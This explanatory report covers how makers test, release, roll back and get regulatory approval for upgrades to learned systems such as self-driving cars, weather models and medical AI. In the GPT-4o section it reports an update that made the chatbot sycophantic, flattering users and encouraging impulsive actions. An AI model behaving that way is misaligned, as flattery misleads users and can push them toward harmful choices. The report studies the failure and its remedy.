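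Shadow mode can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new controller, because they see only what the old one does. It also hides errors that build up. Suppose the new controller steers slightly left, moving the car 5 cm a second. In shadow mode the old controller keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each steering proposal from the new one looks almost right. If the new controller were driving, the car could be half a metre off after ten seconds. Chatbots have a similar problem, because the user replies to the old model's answer and nobody learns where a conversation with the new model would have led.

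### How little a small trial can show

Once the new version drives a few cars, other people do react to it. The difficulty is that serious events are rare. Suppose a taxi fleet has one serious event per 10,000 trips with the old version, and the company tries the new version on 20,000 trips. If the two versions are equally safe, it should expect two events. If the new version has double the old rate, it should expect four, but the actual number will vary. If events are independent, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

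e⁻⁴(1 + 4 + 4²/2) = 13e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.24

A company that approved every version with two or fewer events would therefore approve about 24% of the versions that are twice as dangerous and reject 32% of those that are equally safe.

A trial of 200,000 trips is much more informative. The company would expect 20 events from an equally safe version and 40 from one with double the rate. If it withdrew the new version at 29 events, it would withdraw an equally safe version about 3% of the time and keep one with double the rate about as often. However, a version with double the rate would typically reach 29 events after about 145,000 trips, when the old version would have had only 14 or 15, so about half of the events would result from running the trial.

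Counting milder events is faster. If hard braking happens once in 100 trips, 20,000 trips are enough to detect a doubling from 200 cases to 400. But a planner that misses hazards may brake hard less often, so the company also needs evidence that the milder events predict the serious ones.

After a full release, the upgraded cars encounter rare events much sooner, as well as problems that appear only when many cars behave alike, such as a whole fleet choosing the same waiting place. But a full release also removes the comparison group, so if crashes rise in the first snowy month, the company cannot easily tell whether the software or the snow is responsible. Leaving a randomly chosen part of the fleet on the old version for a while would help, though that part would have to be large to compare how often rare events occur.

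### Waymo's twelve release criteria

How far and how fast to expand is a decision for people, and Waymo has published an outline of how it makes that decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicle types.

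| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements lack a passing test, and the risk this leaves |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model of a reference driver |
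| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieval |
| Rules of the road | Scenario test scores and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
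| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether teams resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring in service can find new risks and suspend operations |

The fifth criterion, predicted collision risk, matters most for comparing versions. Waymo combines actual collisions and near misses with simulations of how events might have turned out differently, using data from tests and earlier service. Reviewers compare the resulting rate with a human benchmark. They also check whether predicted performance has worsened since earlier releases, and link any change to specific engineering work. Including near misses provides more data when collisions are few, but it makes the prediction depend on the simulator.

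Approval passes through three levels. Each method has a specialist who recommends targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets before the evaluation began, then makes the decision. It uses no formula to combine the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases. The board also decides which conditions to include, how gradually to deploy the release, and how to divide the fleet's miles between cities. It limits the total number of miles as well, which directly limits the expected number of crashes.

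Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets because they want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. Outsiders can see which questions Waymo asks, but not how much worse than its predecessor a release could be and still pass. Waymo's own people also staff all three levels, so the process relies on the company judging itself strictly.

### A school-bus fault that outlived its fix

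A Waymo release in August 2025 shows the kind of fault that can get past such a process. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's software had an older feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. That change sometimes caused the older feature to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on.

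Waymo widely deployed the release in mid-September, and field monitoring picked up the first known case of the fault on 22 September. In October engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. It reached the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, the last of them eight weeks after the first known case. There were no collisions, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. On 2 December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

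Waymo corrected the fault with newer software instead of restoring the release from before August. This keeps the other improvements, but the correction is also an upgrade and needs its own evidence. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

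At least one later incident had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Replaying the autumn's failures on the corrected software would not have revealed this problem.

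In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A company that has neither a correction nor a suitable earlier version can withdraw the system from some conditions while keeping the software. Waymo did this twice in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping, and Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. Its cars had also entered closed motorway construction zones at least 13 times, which led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles, according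 to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had a fix. Narrowing the operational design domain works even if every earlier version has the same fault, but customers lose part of the service.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI could restore a previous version when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

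OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped OpenAI. Its trial mainly measured approval, which flattery tends to increase, so more users would only have made the company more confident in a misleading result. The taxi trial, by contrast, was unreliable because it had too few events.

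The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only about five days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a great many people could have used the faulty version before it was withdrawn. A slower rollout would have given the company time to read the early feedback while fewer people were affected.

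OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when trial results look good. It also planned to let users volunteer to test some releases early.

### Weather forecasts from two kinds of model

Most makers keep the old version for a few weeks or months. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a physics-based system beside a learned one since February 2025. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from physical equations, and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned to predict it from decades of past data. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF still does not intend to replace physics-based modelling, according to its *Newsletter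 No. 187* (2026).

This arrangement suits weather forecasting unusually well because a forecast does not change the weather. Both systems can predict the same day and be scored against the same observations, so the main weakness of shadow mode hardly matters here. ECMWF also runs new versions beside current ones before release. ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026) describes how, after earlier scientific testing and real-time runs, it began giving users live test data from an IFS upgrade called Cycle 50r1 in February 2026. Users had nearly twelve weeks to try the data in their own software before the upgrade went live on 12 May.

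However, the AIFS depends on the physics-based system, because each AIFS forecast starts from that system's analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, land and sea. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes how this dependence caused a fault nicknamed "rain pox". The AIFS worked well until a new IFS version changed the soil-moisture values in the analysis. It then began to predict patches of rain far from any real weather system. In training it had learned an unphysical link from soil moisture to rain, when the main effect is of rain on soil moisture.

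ECMWF corrected the soil-moisture inputs and retrained the model in the summer of 2025, reducing the weight of soil moisture in training by a factor of 100. The false rain disappeared, and ECMWF reported that overall skill was equivalent though not identical. The model's weights had not changed when the fault appeared, so a check for changes to the AIFS would have found none. ECMWF could still compare the model's output with the physics-based forecasts.

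### When the old version no longer fits

The 2026 upgrade would have been harder to reverse. Cycle 50r1 produced a more accurate analysis, but starting the existing AIFS from that analysis made its forecasts significantly worse, according to Sleigh (2026) in *ECMWF Updates*. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) therefore retrained the model, as they describe in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. When they finished the training on five months of new data alone, the model either fit those months too closely or didn't learn the new conditions properly. Mixing the new data with older operational data worked better. ECMWF released the retrained model, AIFS v2, on the same day as the physics upgrade.

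Whether AIFS v2 improved on v1.1, the previous version, depends on the baseline. Chantry and colleagues first compared v2 on the new analysis with v1.1 on the old one. Over the first five days, v2 was mostly better, but its errors in Arctic temperatures near the surface were up to 30% larger. Those losses were less evident when they checked the forecasts against observations instead of the analysis. When they then ran both versions on the new analysis, v2 was clearly better. The first comparison shows what forecasters would notice after the switch, and the second shows whether restoring v1.1 would help. To restore v1.1 with its old accuracy, ECMWF would also have to restore the old analysis.

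A baseline can go stale in this way without anyone changing it. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, tested four learned models from other organisations on two months of the new analysis. PanguWeather and FourCastNet performed about as before, but GraphCast and Aurora, both of which had received extra training to suit ECMWF's operational data, got worse. Such training helps produce the best forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact inputs. ECMWF stopped running all four in real time, partly because newer models had overtaken them.

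The motorway car's old planner could become outdated in the same way if the maker replaced the cameras or if road markings changed. The hand-written controller may stay usable longer because it depends on fewer inputs, but the maker still has to check that its distance readings mean what they used to.

Changing a data format can also prevent a return to the old version. ECMWF plans to deliver all its forecasts in GRIB2, a newer version of a standard weather data format, after a six-month test phase. ECMWF's *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts* tells users that the change is not optional. Once users have rewritten their software for GRIB2, going back to the older format could break it. The same problem occurs when a new version of a product saves customer records that the old version cannot read. One precaution is to make sure both versions can read the new records before the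 new version starts writing them, and to keep it that way until going back is unlikely.

Users come to rely on an upgrade's new features and behavior as well as its formats. AIFS v2 added wave forecasts, which v1.1 did not have. If ECMWF restored v1.1, a shipping company that relied on them would lose them, but it could use the physics-based wave forecasts instead. Habits are harder to replace. Someone who has spent a year in a car that pulls out promptly may be caught off guard when the old controller is restored and the car hesitates. Going back also restores the old version's errors, as it would for users of Llama 3.1.

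A maker can find many of these problems early by keeping the old version in shadow mode after the release, where it receives current inputs and engineers can see when its performance starts to fall. They can also practise returning a few cars to the old version, since shadow mode does not test the switch itself. If the old version needs retraining to cope with new conditions, it becomes a new version, and only part of its safety record carries over.

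## How regulators approve changes

A carmaker may need a regulator's permission to install a new planner, even if it tests the planner thoroughly, releases it in stages and keeps the old version ready. Regulators approve a product on evidence about a particular version, so they need a rule for later changes. US medical-device law lets the regulator approve planned changes in advance, together with the tests that each must pass. The EU's AI Act allows something similar. Aviation authorities instead approve each fixed version, and the UN's rules for vehicle software mostly follow that approach.

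### Plans that the FDA approves with the device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrained its software every month might then have to apply every month. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists its intended changes in the application, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

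The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept its three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
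- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens when the maker has made them all.

The FDA wants a plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or supporting another make of scanner. A plan to "improve the model" would be too vague. The device must keep its intended use, and by law it must already be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker can't get a poor device authorised by promising to fix it later.

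The protocol needs test data that wasn't used in training, generally from different hospitals. The FDA also asks how the maker will prevent bias if it reuses test data. Suppose a maker retrains a model 20 times, tests every version on the same 1,000 cases and releases the one with the best score. If all 20 versions are 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best score will be nearly 92% on average, by chance. Versions of the same model tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

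If a new version fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. It may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. The guidance is not legally binding, but makers must follow the plans that the FDA has authorised. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can respond by having the device seized or seeking a court injunction.

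### An alarm for intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

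The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The maker has to show that the new version's true sensitivity is above 88%. If the new version detects 360 of 400 recorded episodes, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence range runs from about 87% to 93%. The lower end is below 88%, so the new version fails. If it detects 900 of 1,000, the range is about 88.1% to 91.9%, and it passes. The maker must also show a significant fall in false alarms. After meeting both requirements, the maker can update the labelling, tell users about the change and release the new version without an application.

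In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves the software's sensitivity and false-alarm rate unchanged but enables it to predict instability before it begins. This could be more valuable than fewer false alarms, but the maker must submit a new application before claiming this ability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so there is no agreed standard for judging them.

A permitted change also needs a new application if the maker doesn't follow the protocol. In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the software but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so the plan no longer covers the change. For software that assesses skin lesions, the plan covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not thermal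 cameras or a version for patients to use themselves.

Makers have begun to use such plans on real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. The maker also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients to confirm that it was not meaningfully worse.

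The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, because a new version can match the original and still be worse than the one it replaces. If one update raised the alarm's sensitivity to 95% and the next lowered it to 89%, the second would pass against the original even though it missed more than twice as many episodes as the first.

### The version that later devices must match

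For most new devices in the United States, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate, instead of fully proving that it is safe and effective. When a maker has updated the predicate under a plan, the FDA needs to know which version to use for the comparison.

Under section 515C of the device statute (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* in the U.S. Code), only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan may serve as the predicate, the device with which a competitor's is compared. Suppose the intensive-care alarm originally gave ten false alarms a day and its maker has since cut this to four. A competitor whose alarm gives eight would still be compared with the original ten. If updates had instead lowered the alarm's sensitivity from 90% to 88.5%, within the permitted margin, the competitor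 would still be compared with the original 90%.

This protection can end if the maker files a new application for the updated device and the FDA clears it, because that version can then become a predicate too. The FDA says it will need to understand the device's current performance when it reviews the new application, but it does not intend to reassess whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

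### Few devices have a plan

Dabek and colleagues counted 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. Their study is Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, summarises what the public documents for those 43 devices contain:

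| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

So an outsider could not find all four elements for about 12 of the 43 devices. The plans may still be complete, because makers can leave trade secrets out of public summaries. But a hospital might not be able to find out how the maker would test the next update.

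Timing may explain some of the low uptake, since the final guidance came out only in December 2024, almost two years into the three-year period. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, and concluded that other barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be that a plan requires a maker to know early on what it will want to change.

Describing changes in advance is particularly hard for devices built on generative AI. Their behaviour can change with the underlying model, the prompts or the documents the software retrieves, and another company may control the model. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that the supplier may update its model after the device is on sale. The device maker could hardly have described that update in advance. The FDA published a discussion paper on these devices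 in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no new requirements, and formal guidance is still to come.

### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. If anyone later makes a substantial modification, the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. A customer who makes the change can become the system's legal provider.

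According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning changes in the first one. The Act also specifies that changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

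For example, a provider's first assessment might cover a plan to retrain a recruitment system each month on recent applications, as long as its error rates for men and women stay within two percentage points of each other. A retrained version with a four-point gap would fall outside that plan and probably affect compliance as well.

The Act does not specify how detailed these plans must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, whereas the FDA has published dozens of questions for makers to consider. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. If an assessor accepted "periodic retraining" with no limits on performance, the exception could cover almost any new version.

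A new assessment need not repeat every test. The Act's concept comes from general EU product law, and under the Commission's guide to that law, makers need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. With a learned component, it is hard to show which aspects are unaffected, because retraining can change any part of the system's behaviour.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Most systems already on the market by then will stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design, so an upgrade could bring an old system under them.

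The amendment also narrows which components count as safety components. A learned component intended only to optimise performance or add convenience does not qualify just because it is inside a regulated machine. The high-risk rules might therefore not apply to a controller that saves energy in a lift, but they would apply to one that prevents the doors from closing on people.

As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

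### Cases the EU rule leaves open

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the modification is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the same system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
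- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

The third change involves no new code or training data, yet it could affect applicants more than a retraining would. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the retailer raises the cut-off so that the shortlist falls from 200 people to 50. The model gives everyone the same score as before, but 150 people lose their chance of an interview. The change's status as substantial probably depends on whether the first assessment covered the full range of settings. A vendor that tested only the default cut-off would have no evidence about other cut-offs.

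In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital has several AI systems that use one another's results. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. The provider of System A retrains it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose System C gives tighter alarm limits to patients with an estimated risk above 10%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12% to 8%. The new estimate may be better, but the patient now gets looser limits, which System C's maker chose and tested using the old estimates. The update may therefore make the patient less safe, even though it improved System A and left System C unchanged.

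Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the Act is unclear about who should test the combination. The motorway car has the same problem when a new perception module alters what the gate receives, but a single maker is responsible for both. In the hospital, someone would at least have to tell System C's provider about the update. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little about how companies should notify each other of changes.

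The test is also hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because it compares a changed system with an assessed one, and a chatbot sold for general use has no high-risk assessment to serve as the baseline. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a chatbot clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A company's status is less clear when its personnel staff gradually start asking the chatbot to summarise and compare CVs.

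When a provider sends some customers' requests to a new version, this may count as testing that version or as putting a modified system into service. In the second case, if the change is substantial, the provider would need a new assessment before starting the trial meant to show whether the change was worthwhile. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, with requirements such as a test plan and informed consent.

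### Approving each version of an aircraft

Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design, and the maker needs approval to change it. Under American rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the maker must submit evidence for them. A new neural network for collision avoidance would almost certainly be a major change.

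This system assumes a fixed design to examine. Learned AI, the FAA's term for AI that stays frozen between releases, can therefore go through the existing process one version at a time. Learning AI, which changes in service, does not fit this process because it would differ from the certified design after its first update.

Even a frozen network needs a replacement for the usual chain from requirement to code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement learning assurance. The idea came from a joint study with a Swiss start-up, Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Instead of tracing each weight to a requirement, engineers show that they controlled and checked every stage that produced the weights. In outline, they:

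1. write requirements for the learned component, including the conditions in which it must work;
2. turn these into requirements for the data, and check that the data meet them;
3. train the model, and test on separate data whether it performs well on new cases and tolerates small disturbances;
4. convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and test it again;
5. install it and check the complete system against the original requirements.

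The fourth stage matters because a model trained on a large computer may store each weight with seven significant digits, while the aircraft's computer may have room for only two or three. Rounding millions of weights can change some of the model's answers, so tests of the original do not fully cover the version installed on the aircraft.

When engineers retrain the component, they can usually keep the requirements from the first stage and some of the data checks from the second, but they have to repeat most of the rest. If that work took four months, the maker could release at most three versions a year unless it worked on several at once.

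Agreeing on what evidence satisfies these aims is harder than stating them, so EASA commissioned a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to identify concrete ways for makers to comply. Researchers are still proposing their own frameworks, including the one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

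### The unfinished aviation standard

A shared standard would spare each applicant from negotiating the evidence separately. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, for the same text. As a process standard, it describes the work developers must do and the evidence they must keep, but it does not set an error rate that every network must achieve.

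The draft covers the development of a learned component from its requirements and data through training to installation, and is meant to be used alongside the existing standards for aircraft systems and software. It concentrates on models that engineers train before release and then freeze. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with a target date of June 2027.

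The committee has repeatedly needed more time. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the committee's slides for an FAA meeting gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). But in June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and the target moved to December 2026.

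If the standard were published, authorities would still have to decide whether to accept it as a way of meeting their rules, and the first applicants would have to show that it works in practice. Each version would still need to be assessed, but the second assessment should take less work than the first because the maker and the authority would already agree on what evidence to produce.

### Software updates for cars

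Many countries, including EU members and Japan, approve a type of car before its maker may sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, from 2020, sets out how makers in these countries must handle software updates, with separate requirements for the maker and the car.

The maker needs a certified system for managing updates and must renew the certificate every three years. For each update, the maker must identify which vehicles will receive it, check that it is compatible with them and determine whether it affects anything covered by an existing approval. If it does, the maker must go to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the maker can release the update without going to the authority.

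The car must protect the update against tampering and install it safely. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protection is narrower than being able to withdraw a bad upgrade, because the car can drive badly even when the update was installed correctly.

Each set of approved software in a car can carry an identification number linked to the regulation that covers it, such as the regulation on automated lane keeping. When an update leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer changes the number. An inspector can then use it to check whether a particular car's software matches what the authority approved.

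A manufacturer clearly needs new approval to raise the top speed for automated driving, but not to update the music player. Retraining the motorway car's planner is harder to classify. Its speed limit, sensors and listed functions may all stay the same, so the approval documents might need no changes. But the authority tested the old weights, and the retrained planner might fail one of those tests. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether the change needs approval, so much depends on how thoroughly it checks the new planner.

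The United States has no equivalent approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Waymo therefore sets its own release criteria.

### What triggers a new approval

| Regime | The maker can usually proceed alone if | A new approval is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The plan covers the change and the maker followed the protocol | A change outside the plan could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
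| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The first assessment planned for the change, or it affects neither compliance nor purpose | An unplanned change affects compliance or alters the purpose |
| Aircraft | The change is minor and the maker uses an accepted procedure | The change is major |
| UN vehicle rules | The update affects nothing covered by an existing approval | The update affects an approved system or function |

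Suppose four makers each retrain a learned component every month without changing its purpose. A medical device maker could release twelve versions a year under one FDA plan if all of them passed their tests. The provider of a recruitment system could do the same under the AI Act if its first assessment covered the retraining. An aircraft maker would probably have to seek approval twelve times. A carmaker might need between zero and twelve approvals, depending on what each retraining affected.

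The regimes also differ in who sees the results before release. The FDA examines the tests and pass marks in advance, but the maker runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. For a major aircraft change, the authority or someone it has authorised can examine the results for that version. This outside review takes longer, but it gives an outsider a chance to notice a problem the plan missed. Approval in advance works best when the maker can predict what might go wrong, as with a retrained alarm whose main risk is missing more patients. It is poorly suited to upgrades meant to add new abilities, like the planner that handles busy junctions.

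### When small changes add up

The main objection to letting makers proceed alone is that a series of small, permitted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the intensive-care alarm starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each version may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last. If every update loses 1.5 points, each one passes, but after five updates the alarm detects only 82.5% of episodes. It then misses 175 in every 1,000, compared with 100 at the start.

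Testing each version against the original device, as the FDA advises, prevents this gradual decline. The first update, at 88.5%, is within two points of the original 90%, but the second, at 87%, is not. The rule on predicates applies the same principle to competitors' devices. The protection weakens if the FDA later clears an updated version at 88.5%, because a new device with the same two-point margin could then go down to 86.5%.

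Different kinds of change can also interact. The FDA asks makers to assess each change separately, explain how the changes affect one another and describe their total effect. A plan with three changes allows seven combinations, counting each change alone, each pair and all three together. A plan with five allows 31. Testing every combination becomes impractical as changes are added, which is a good reason to keep plans short.

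Schnurr suggests a different safeguard for the EU, a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. This could catch changes that no single measurement reveals, such as a recruitment system that has gradually come to influence promotions. Schnurr also warns that reviews would raise compliance costs. The value of the reviews would depend on how often they happen, because a provider that updates every week could make 52 changes between annual reviews.

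In aviation, the FAA already considers all relevant earlier changes when it decides whether a new change to an aircraft is significant. If it is, the manufacturer generally has to meet the latest safety rules instead of those in force when the aircraft was first certified. The three-year renewal under the UN vehicle rules is a weaker check because it covers the manufacturer's procedures, not how far the car's behaviour has moved from the version first approved.

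Negative flips can also build up over several updates while the average stays the same. Suppose the original alarm detects 900 of 1,000 test episodes, and each update makes it miss ten of those but catch ten that the original missed. After five updates, sensitivity is still 90%, but the alarm could miss 50 episodes that the original caught. The FDA asks for tests on high-risk subgroups, which would expose the problem if the 50 had something in common. It does not ask for a count of negative flips against the original, though a maker that kept the original and its test cases could easily produce one.

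The original can also become too weak a baseline. If hospitals start treating sicker patients, the original alarm might detect only 84% of current episodes. A new version that detected 83% would be within two points of the original on the same patients, but seven points below the 90% on which the FDA based its decision. To prevent this, a maker can require each new version both to come close to the original on current data and to stay above a fixed minimum, here 88%. If no version can reach that minimum any more, the hospitals have changed in a way the maker's plan did not anticipate.

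## Records that let an outsider check an upgrade

A maker that retrains its software under an approved plan also decides whether the new version has passed. Anyone checking that decision later, perhaps after an accident, depends on the maker's records. An upgrade is auditable if a competent outsider can establish what changed, why the maker judged the new version safe and what the system did afterwards, without taking the maker's word for it.

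For the motorway car, the outsider would need:

- the identity of each version, meaning its exact weights, code, data and settings;
- its lineage, which links the training data and the training run to the finished weights;
- test results for the old and new versions on the same cases, listed case by case;
- the reasons for approval, with dates, names and the pass marks that applied;
- a runtime log of every gate decision and every takeover.

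These records also have to refer to one another precisely. If the maker built version 14 twice, a log entry that lists the software only as "version 14" doesn't identify which build was used.

### Identifying a version

A version number is only a label, so auditors rely on a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one weight from 0.731 to 0.732 produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. An auditor can confirm that a car has the software the maker tested by hashing the car's file and comparing the result with the hash in the test report.

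The car can become less safe even if the weights don't change. If someone edits a settings file and cuts the gate's allowance for distance errors from 1.5 m to 0.5 m, the planner's hash stays the same, so the maker has to hash the code and settings too.

In model signing, the maker lists the hashes of all these files and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if someone changes the list, the signature is no longer valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature can cover weights, configuration files and data sets.

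A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show that the planner is safe. It is also useful only if somebody checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

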